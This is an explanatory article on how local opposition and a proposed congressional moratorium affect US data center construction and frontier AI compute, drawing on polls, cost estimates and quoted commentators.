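Local opposition can stop construction without a treaty or a vote in Congress. In the first quarter of 2026, it blocked or delayed about 75 data center projects worth $130 billion, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Both figures include delayed projects that may still open.

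The October poll found that 66 percent of Americans opposed building new data centers in the US and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, with 49 percent against one in their area, including 31 percent strongly against. Opposition crosses party lines. In the October poll, 58 percent of Republicans opposed a data center near them, even though Trump strongly supports building more.

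Residents complain mostly about electricity bills and noise, and HR NEWS argues that bills matter more than abstract fears about AI. A company that pays for its own power supply might therefore win a town over without making its models any safer. People who worry about losing control of AI have gained allies, but those allies could drop their opposition once their bills stop rising.

Local opposition has probably had little effect on frontier development so far. The 75 projects were worth about $1.7 billion each on average. Training a frontier model in three months would take 320,000 H100 chips, which would cost nearly $10 billion at $30,000 each. Most of the projects were therefore probably too small for such a run, unless their stated value left out the chips. Training sites also don't have to be near users, so a developer turned away by one town can look for another with enough power,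 or build abroad.

Praveen Agrawal, a banker quoted by NDTV, expects capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028, but sees more danger to projects planned after that. Widespread delays would add up by then. A developer whose computing power would normally double every year would have about 30 percent less at any given time if each new site opened six months late. It could still protect its largest training runs by serving fewer customers or raising prices.

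A national halt would be harder to avoid. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June to pause construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards against AI's dangers. It hasn't become law, and it would not slow construction in China, which The Brussels Times expects to connect new data centers to the grid without a political fight. If the bill passed, the United States would lose some of its lead, and developers could use the delay however they liked.
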